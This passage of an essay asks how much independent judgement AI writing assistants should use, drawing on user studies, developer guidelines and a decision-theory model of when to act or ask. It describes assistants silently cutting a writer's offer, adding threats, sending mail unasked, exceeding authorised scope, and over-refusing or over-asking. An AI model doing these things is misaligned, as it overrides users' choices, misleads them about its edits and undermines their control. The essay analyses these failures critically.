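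The researchers then tried to fix the problem in the model. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced the extra extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more success generating several paragraphs and picking the one that two specially trained models predicted would be closest to the writer's stance. This cut the effect to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The chosen paragraphs also sounded less confident, clear and knowledgeable, all qualities the writers liked. For readers, sounding sure of an opinion and sounding extreme seem closely connected.

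### Do writers change their minds?

An assistant might change what the writer believes as well as the text. That would make fidelity harder to judge, because the writer would then agree with the altered text. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, who also worked on the study of reactive writing. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who had an assistant biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

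Two later experiments extended this to other subjects. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an assistant that made biased autocomplete suggestions. In a survey after the task, the attitudes of those who had used the assistant had moved towards its position. The questions included whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reported the study's publication in March 2026. Many people already have opinions on these questions, so the effect is not limited to unfamiliar subjects.

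Scientific American reported that participants generally did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed. The researchers warned some people about the bias before the task and others after it, but their attitudes still shifted.

These experiments come close to the test needed in the case of the undecided tenant, in which researchers give writers different suggestions and see whether their decisions follow them. Because the researchers chose which way the assistant leaned, they can attribute the difference in opinions to the suggestions. The results don't show how long the change lasts, since a survey straight after the task may partly reflect what people have just been writing about. They also don't show that ordinary assistants have the same effect, because the researchers biased these assistants on purpose. An assistant that leaned one way on one topic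 and another way on the next might have no overall effect on anyone's politics.

### Why influence can feel like control

Writers in these studies could reject any suggestion and change any word, so in one sense they were right to feel in control. But this ability only protects writers who use it. When Röttger and colleagues told people to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, people changed nothing in 77% of cases.

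Rejecting a suggestion also doesn't undo all of its influence, because the writer has already read it. Suppose the undecided tenant deletes the suggestion to withhold the rent and writes a milder sentence about paying it late. The assistant wrote none of that sentence, but it turned a letter about heating into a letter about rent. The tenant chose freely, but the assistant affected which options came to mind. Barandiaran and Almendros's idea of midtended agency covers cases like this, if the tenant adopts the thought as their own. Bhat and colleagues compare such systems to news media, which can set the agenda for a discussion without determining what people conclude.

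To notice this kind of influence, writers would have to know what they would have written without the assistant, and they usually don't. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had already written their own paragraphs and could compare the two versions side by side, and most still preferred the AI one.

They may have checked whether they agreed with the text instead of whether it said what they meant. Writers tend to do this when they reread a paragraph, and they can agree with a sentence that is more confident than anything they would have written, so a small change in emphasis is easy to miss. People do seem to notice when the style isn't theirs. Compared with people who had no assistant, the extensive users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about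 as satisfied with the result. An assistant that copied their style would remove the difference they noticed, without necessarily making the argument any more their own.

Rismani and colleagues concluded from their interviews that people's feeling of control came more from what the interface allowed them to do than from what they knew about the system. Buttons for accepting, rejecting and undoing give people real power over each suggestion without showing them which way the suggestions lean.

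Writers can also feel they have little control even when the text matches what they mean. A writer with a strict human editor, for example, may feel overruled on every page and still publish exactly the argument they started with.

### Error, bias or goal?

When an assistant's edits keep moving text in the same direction, there are simpler explanations than the assistant having a goal. The failures that Laban and colleagues found look mostly like plain errors. Nobody has suggested, for example, that a model scrambled a textile pattern on purpose. The failures occur in some runs and not in others, and are far more common in some fields than in others.

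The edits to the students' essays are different. Three models from three companies moved the essays in the same direction, which suggests that the models share a bias, because errors without a common cause would have scattered the essays. Both Abdulhai and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the stage of training in which developers reward outputs that people rate highly. If raters tend to like text that sounds informed, confident and cheerful, a model can learn to make everybody's text sound like that, whatever the writer wanted. Neither team tested this, and the bias could also come from the text that the models first learned from. Researchers could check by having one model edit the same drafts before and after it is trained on ratings.

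An assistant can have a trained bias without having a goal. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, an agent would adapt if its actions had different effects. An assistant with the goal of making letters persuasive would tone them down if it learned that this landlord distrusts confident people, while one with only a habit of confident writing would not. The failure of the stance-preserving instruction suggests a habit, but only weakly, because a system pursuing its own goal might also ignore an instruction. None of these experiments changed the effects of the edits while keeping the request the same.

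Butlin's account makes the distinction less sharp, because a style that a model learned for the sake of later ratings may serve a goal in his minimal sense. That goal would still concern whatever earned the ratings. The models' edits tended to make the students' essays more favourable to self-driving cars, but a general preference for positive, forward-looking text would have had the same result, so the edits aren't a reason to think that the models want more of these cars on the road.

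One letter isn't enough to tell which of these explanations applies to the tenant's missing offer. Someone would have to give the assistant many letters that contain offers and ask it to correct only the spelling. If it dropped a few offers along with a few demands and dates, that would suggest error. If it regularly removed offers but kept the demands, it would have a bias. And if it removed offers only when they weakened the writer's position, and began to keep them once it learned that the landlord responds better to a compromise, there would be some reason to say it was pursuing a goal, though not one the writer had given it.

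## How much independent judgement should a writing assistant exercise?

A human secretary who cut the offer to wait from the tenant's letter might argue that the tenant wanted heat, that the offer gave the landlord weeks to do nothing, and that the letter was stronger without it. Whether this is a good defence depends on how much the tenant had left to the secretary's judgement. The same is true of an AI assistant, whether or not it has intentions, because developers and users can leave a great deal to software or almost nothing.

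### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about how much freedom voters should give their representatives. A delegate follows the voters' instructions, while a trustee does what he or she judges to be in the voters' interest, even when the voters would have chosen differently.

Edmund Burke made the best-known case for trustees in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774, just after the city's other new member of parliament had promised to follow their instructions. Burke said that their wishes should carry great weight with him, but that he owed them his judgement and would betray them if he gave it up to their opinion. One of his reasons was that Parliament decides after a debate, and he saw no sense in letting people 300 miles away decide before they had heard the arguments. He later supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, which many people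 in Bristol opposed, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election there when it was clear that he would lose.

Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought each side was partly right about what representing someone means. A puppet doesn't represent anybody, because it does nothing of its own, but neither does someone who constantly defies the voters. On her account, representatives use their own judgement in the voters' interest, should not normally be at odds with the voters' wishes, and owe an explanation when they are.

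The first reason for a writing assistant to act as a delegate is that the words are the user's. Burke voted in his own name, but the letter goes out under the tenant's name and is supposed to say what the tenant means, which the tenant knows better than anyone. The tenant also knows things the assistant is never told. Perhaps the landlord kept his word last time, or the tenant will need a reference from him in the spring. An assistant that has only the letter to go on may see the offer to wait as weak bargaining.

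The case for a trustee is that people often use an assistant because they don't know how to write what they need. Carrying out an instruction like "make it firmer" requires choices, so a strict delegate would have to ask about every sentence. A tenant who has never written a complaint may not know that a firm letter usually sets a deadline, and a good adviser who noticed that theirs didn't would tell them.

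Burke's practical argument applies well to an inbox assistant, because when the tenant gives a standing instruction on Monday, they cannot take into account the reply the landlord sends on Thursday night. It applies badly when the tenant is at the keyboard, because a chat assistant can ask a question and have an answer in seconds, whereas Burke could not consult Bristol before each vote.

Critics of the delegate model complain of servility. The philosopher Thomas Hill described servility in 1973 as a failure to understand or value one's own rights, and his examples included a wife who defers to her husband in everything. A machine could be servile in that sense only if it had rights to undervalue, so the charge depends on whether it has moral standing. A more ordinary worry is that an eager assistant will please users in ways that harm them, for example by calling a bad letter excellent.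 According to TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals*, OpenAI has tried persona wording that tells the model to "feel no obligation to be subservient". That may change the assistant's manner, but manner doesn't determine how much latitude it takes. An assistant could talk to the tenant as an equal and still follow every instruction, or speak deferentially while rewriting the whole letter.

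The usual complaint about trustees is paternalism, meaning that they override people's choices for their own good. An assistant that deletes an angry sentence because the tenant will regret it has made a decision that belonged to the tenant, even if it is right about the regret. Suggesting a deadline isn't paternalistic, because the tenant can say no. Secrecy makes paternalism much worse. Bristol's voters knew where Burke stood and could vote him out, but a tenant who never notices the missing offer can't object. If the assistant had removed the offer and said so at the top of its reply, as Pitkin's duty to explain would suggest, the tenant could have put it back.

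### What the developers prescribe

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and neither company wants a pure delegate or a pure trustee. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one might be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal. By this standard, threatening to withhold rent was clearly too liberal, and so was deleting the offer, unless "firmer" covered it.

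Besides following instructions, Claude is meant to consider the user's deeper goals, unstated preferences, right to make their own decisions and long-term wellbeing. In one of the constitution's examples, Claude notices other bugs while fixing one in a program, and should point them out but not necessarily fix them. An assistant could likewise mention the missing deadline and leave the letter unchanged. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants something done, it can say so, but should then try to do it the user's way.

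OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the model and the user to share a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy" when a task involves several steps in the real world. The scope covers what the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. If asked to book a business trip to London, for instance, the model should first propose a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and wait for the user to agree. It may not go beyond the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

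OpenAI lists sending emails as a side effect, along with spending money and deleting files. It says the model should keep such effects minimal, proportionate to the task and easy to reverse. In an example close to the tenant's case, the model can advise a user on how to approach a peer they are having trouble with, but it should never message the peer on its own.

Sending the tenant's letter would therefore have broken OpenAI's rules, and probably Anthropic's too. The two companies differ more over what should hold a model back. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't cover every situation and training a model on a narrow rule can teach it a broader lesson nobody intended. Its example is a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might learn that it cares more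 about covering itself than about the people it talks to. Anthropic still accepts firm rules where mistakes would be severe or individual judgement may not be reliable enough.

OpenAI instead ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Fixed rules come first, then instructions from OpenAI, the product's developer and the user, and last, defaults that context alone can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) justifies this ranking by arguing that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI still judges some of these questions because it has to write the rules that users can't override, but those rules are few and public, so people can at least argue with them.

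This difference matters most for refusals. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI's model should refuse a request only if the chain of command requires it, and must not act as an enforcer of law or morality. Anthropic wants Claude to be free to refuse on ethical grounds, even when the request comes from Anthropic. In principle, then, Claude could object to writing a lawful but spiteful letter for a tenant, and OpenAI's rules would not support that objection. It is unclear how often this would happen, because Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid lecturing people and refusing reasonable requests.

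OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should be able to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects both following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. This is close to Anthropic's formulation, but thezvi thinks the contrast between the companies has, if anything, grown, because OpenAI still writes rules for how models should act while Anthropic emphasises character.

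Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, so users can explicitly override it. In 2025 it was a fixed rule. The change could matter to anyone who lets an assistant send email. The blogger regrets it but cites an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the assistant is still banned from exceeding the agreed scope for the user's own good.

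These documents describe how developers want their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because, as Reuters reported, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

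### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Neither company gives a figure for how sure a model should be that the user wants a change. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, worked out a way to calculate one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut examined the email a user was reading and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. The program prepared a calendar entry if the probability was high enough, asked first if it was lower, and did nothing if it was lower still.

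Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, since the program may or may not act and the user may or may not want it to. A simplified version counts doing nothing as zero. If a wanted change gains g, an unwanted one costs l, and p is the probability that the user wants it, making the change is worth on average

pg − (1 − p)l.

This is positive, so the assistant should act, when

p > l / (l + g).

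Suppose, using invented numbers, that each change the tenant wants in the letter gains 1 point. An unwanted comma loses only 0.25, because it does little harm and the tenant can take it out again. An unwanted threat loses 4, and sending the letter when the tenant didn't want it sent loses 99. If p is the probability that the tenant wants an action, the assistant should correct the comma if p is above 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. It should add the threat only if p is above 0.8, and send the letter only if p is above 0.99. The assistant can therefore be right to correct the comma but wrong to send the letter, even if it is equally sure that the tenant wants each.

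The assistant could also ask the tenant first and make the change only if the tenant says yes. Asking is then worth pg − c, where c is the burden of the question, mostly on the tenant's time and patience. Asking is better than acting when c is less than (1 − p)l, the average harm from going ahead unasked. It is better than doing nothing when c is less than pg, the average benefit the tenant would otherwise miss. The assistant should ask when both are true, that is, when p lies between c/g and 1 − c/l. The table shows the results for c = 0.1.

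| Change | Cost if unwanted | Without the option to ask, act if p is above | With the option, ask if p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a comma | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.6 |
| Add a threat | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.975 |
| Send the letter | 99 | 0.99 | 0.1 and 0.999 |

An assistant that is 99.5% sure the tenant wants the letter sent would send it if it couldn't ask. If the inconvenience of a question counts as only 0.1, it should still ask, because the 0.5% chance that it is wrong carries an expected harm of about 0.5 on the same scale.

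Asking never makes sense once c reaches lg/(l + g), which is 0.2 for the comma. If the tenant finds questions at least that annoying, the assistant should correct the comma or leave it alone without asking. For sending, the limit is 0.99, nearly as much as a wanted email is worth. This fits Anthropic's guidance, which calls for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous but treats needless questions on simple tasks as a fault.

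### What the calculation leaves out

Horvitz's rule doesn't determine whether an assistant should act as a delegate or a trustee, because it doesn't define "wanted". A delegate would take p to be the probability that the tenant would approve the change if asked now, while a trustee would take it to be the probability that the change serves the tenant's interests. The calculation is the same in both cases, so an assistant could follow the rule perfectly and still be as paternalistic as its designers chose to make it.

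It also needs a reliable value of p. LookOut could learn from whether people went on to schedule a meeting, but an assistant helping the tenant for the first time has only a few lines of text to work from. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance that people want a threat added, when only 70% do. It will add the threat every time, since 0.95 is above the 0.8 threshold, and lose 0.5 on average. With an accurate estimate of 70%, it would have left the threat out.

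Some users haven't decided what they want. The tenant who stopped typing after "I will" may not yet have a preference for p to measure, and a suggestion can create the preference it was supposed to predict. An assistant that was good at persuading users to accept its changes would then seem to be choosing changes they already wanted.

Small risks also add up over a whole letter. If the assistant makes 30 changes and each has an independent 95% chance of being wanted, the chance that the tenant wants all of them is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. So the letter probably contains at least one change the tenant would reject, even though each change passes the test for a threat.

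The calculation counts harm to the landlord only if somebody includes it in l. Otherwise, a letter that frightens an elderly landlord into paying something he doesn't owe might count as a pure gain for the tenant.

Being almost certain that a user would agree to an action doesn't give an assistant permission to take it. Someone who is 99.5% sure that a neighbour would lend them the car should still ask before taking it, because the neighbour's right to be asked doesn't depend on how predictable the answer is. OpenAI's rule on scope is consistent with this, as it makes no exception for high confidence. An assistant might therefore use Horvitz's rule only to choose among actions it already has permission to take.

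### When the assistant and the writer disagree

Even when the tenant's wishes are clear, there may be a reason to question them. The assistant can comply, do the work and add a note about the problem, ask the tenant and wait for an answer, or refuse. It could also quietly do something else, such as write a milder letter and present it as the firm one the tenant asked for, but Anthropic rules this out. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it has to be open that it isn't helping.

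Suppose the tenant's draft says that they first reported the broken heating in November, but the assistant finds that their earliest email about it is from January. If the assistant says nothing, the tenant may learn of the problem from the landlord's reply. Changing November to January would be worse, because the tenant may have phoned in November. The assistant should leave the sentence as it is and mention the email. If it is about to send the letter itself, it should ask the tenant first, because a note read afterwards would come too late. OpenAI asks for the same care when a user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not".

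The tenant might reply, "I know it was January, but November sounds worse." If the assistant then wrote November, it would be helping to deceive the landlord. OpenAI's model should not mislead third parties by default, although the 2025 rules let users explicitly override this. Their example of an override is a satirical article with invented statistics, which is very different from fraud, and OpenAI warned that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies.

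Clubic describes a harder case from the new version. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means, but customer service says only bereaved travellers are exempt. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. Similarly, the tenant's assistant could write the rest of the letter and say that it won't supply the false date. The tenant can still type "November" themselves, so the refusal barely limits their freedom.

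The assistant should intervene less with a message the tenant may regret. Suppose the flat is freezing at midnight and the tenant wants to call the landlord a parasite. Refusing to write this would be paternalistic, because the insult is lawful, the relationship is the tenant's own, and the tenant may have excellent reasons for ending it. OpenAI's new text, as thezvi quotes it, uses an angry email as an example. Under that text, the model can help the user reflect, but must not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision already made. One sentence of caution is probably enough, such as a reminder that the tenant will need the landlord's cooperation to get the heating repaired. The assistant should then write the requested message as well as it can.

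The case is more complicated if the tenant had told the assistant, on a calm afternoon, never to let them write to the landlord late at night. Both instructions come from the same person, so "do what the user says" doesn't settle which one to follow. OpenAI discusses a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate cake. It says the model should ask once and place the order if the user confirms the exception. As Clubic notes, the model shouldn't ask at all if the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, because the earlier instruction wasn't about that sort of order.

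The blogger thinks people should be able to set themselves stricter rules that are at least a considerable nuisance to undo. That seems right for a rule the user chose, provided there is a way out in an emergency. If the boiler starts leaking gas at midnight, the tenant has to be able to write to the landlord. A delay in the mail program would work better than an assistant that argues, because the tenant would know in advance exactly what the delay does.

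Users can accept risks for themselves but not for other people. In another of OpenAI's examples, reported by Clubic, a user wants a birthday invitation for Leo, a friend who has recently stopped drinking. The model suggests ramen and mini-golf and doesn't mention his sobriety. If the tenant's letter revealed that a neighbour's baby had been ill, the assistant could point out that the neighbour might not want the landlord to know. A note is enough, because the tenant may already have the neighbour's permission.

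If the tenant wanted to accuse the landlord of a crime they knew he hadn't committed, a note would not be enough. Anthropic says Claude shouldn't help someone make defamatory claims about real people, and the tenant's consent doesn't change that, since the landlord is the one who would suffer. But the landlord's interests can't always count as much as the tenant's, because a firm letter is supposed to be unwelcome. Anthropic says that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing the other side's interests.

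If the tenant asks for a threat to withhold rent, the assistant should mention that in many places tenants who stop paying risk eviction even if the landlord is in the wrong, and then write the threat. The original threat was wrong because the assistant made that choice for the tenant, and it would have been wrong even if withholding the rent had been a good idea.

### Tracked changes, approvals and levels

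Good judgement about when to ask is of limited use if the product hides what the assistant did. Tracked changes show each edit and make it easy to undo, so an unwanted change does less harm as long as the user sees it. They work well for a few corrections, but when an assistant rewrites a whole paragraph, the display may show one block crossed out and another inserted, and the tenant has to compare the two to notice that the offer is missing. An "accept all" button encourages users to skip that comparison.

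Tracked changes also give a comma the same prominence as a concession worth a month of heating. OpenAI suggests a better approach for long lists of side effects, which is to put the key points first and provide a full record on request. For a letter, the assistant could group spelling corrections together and present each change to an offer, demand or deadline separately. The tenant needn't rely entirely on the model to sort the changes, because ordinary software can pick out any edit that changes a date, a sum of money or a name, or that removes a complete sentence. This would have caught the deleted offer, but it would miss a change from "perhaps" to "certainly".

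Requiring approval before sending is a stronger safeguard, since the mail program can block any message the user hasn't approved. But it only helps if people read what they approve, and the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment usually left the assistant's paragraph unchanged. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions can get them into the habit of confirming everything.

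Horvitz's rule shows how much this habit can matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tenant wants the letter sent. If the tenant reads every request for approval properly, asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the tenant clicks "yes" to half of the bad letters without reading them, asking is worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 99) − 0.1, or about −4.2, so it would be better not to offer to send the letter. An assistant that needs approval for sending should therefore ask for few other approvals, and its request should include the sentences the tenant hasn't seen instead of just asking "Send this email?"

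A delay can protect people who don't read carefully at the time. If the mail program held the letter for an hour and the tenant would catch nine out of ten unwanted letters in that hour, the average harm from a mistake would fall from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold for sending would fall from 0.99 to about 0.91. The delay wouldn't help while the tenant is asleep, when an inbox assistant is most likely to be working alone.

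Published levels of autonomy are meant to let people know how independently a system will act before they use it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the system for help, while an observer can only watch and stop it. The paper usefully treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a maker can run even a very capable model at a low level of autonomy.

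However, a single level doesn't describe a whole product well. The tenant may be happy as an observer for spelling, but would want to be a collaborator on tone and an approver for anything the assistant sends. Two products at the same level could also treat the offer quite differently, because a system that always waits for approval before sending a letter may still have rewritten the terms in it.

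OpenAI's idea of a written scope can be more specific. Its 2025 rules describe a record for each task, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. They also describe a timer, after which the model must stop until the user confirms a new scope. For the letter, the record might say that the assistant can correct spelling and choose stronger words, but must leave every offer, demand and date unchanged and cannot use the mail tool. Software can fully block the mail tool and check that the dates haven't changed. The tenant will still have to read the letter to find out whether a stronger word has turned a request into a demand.
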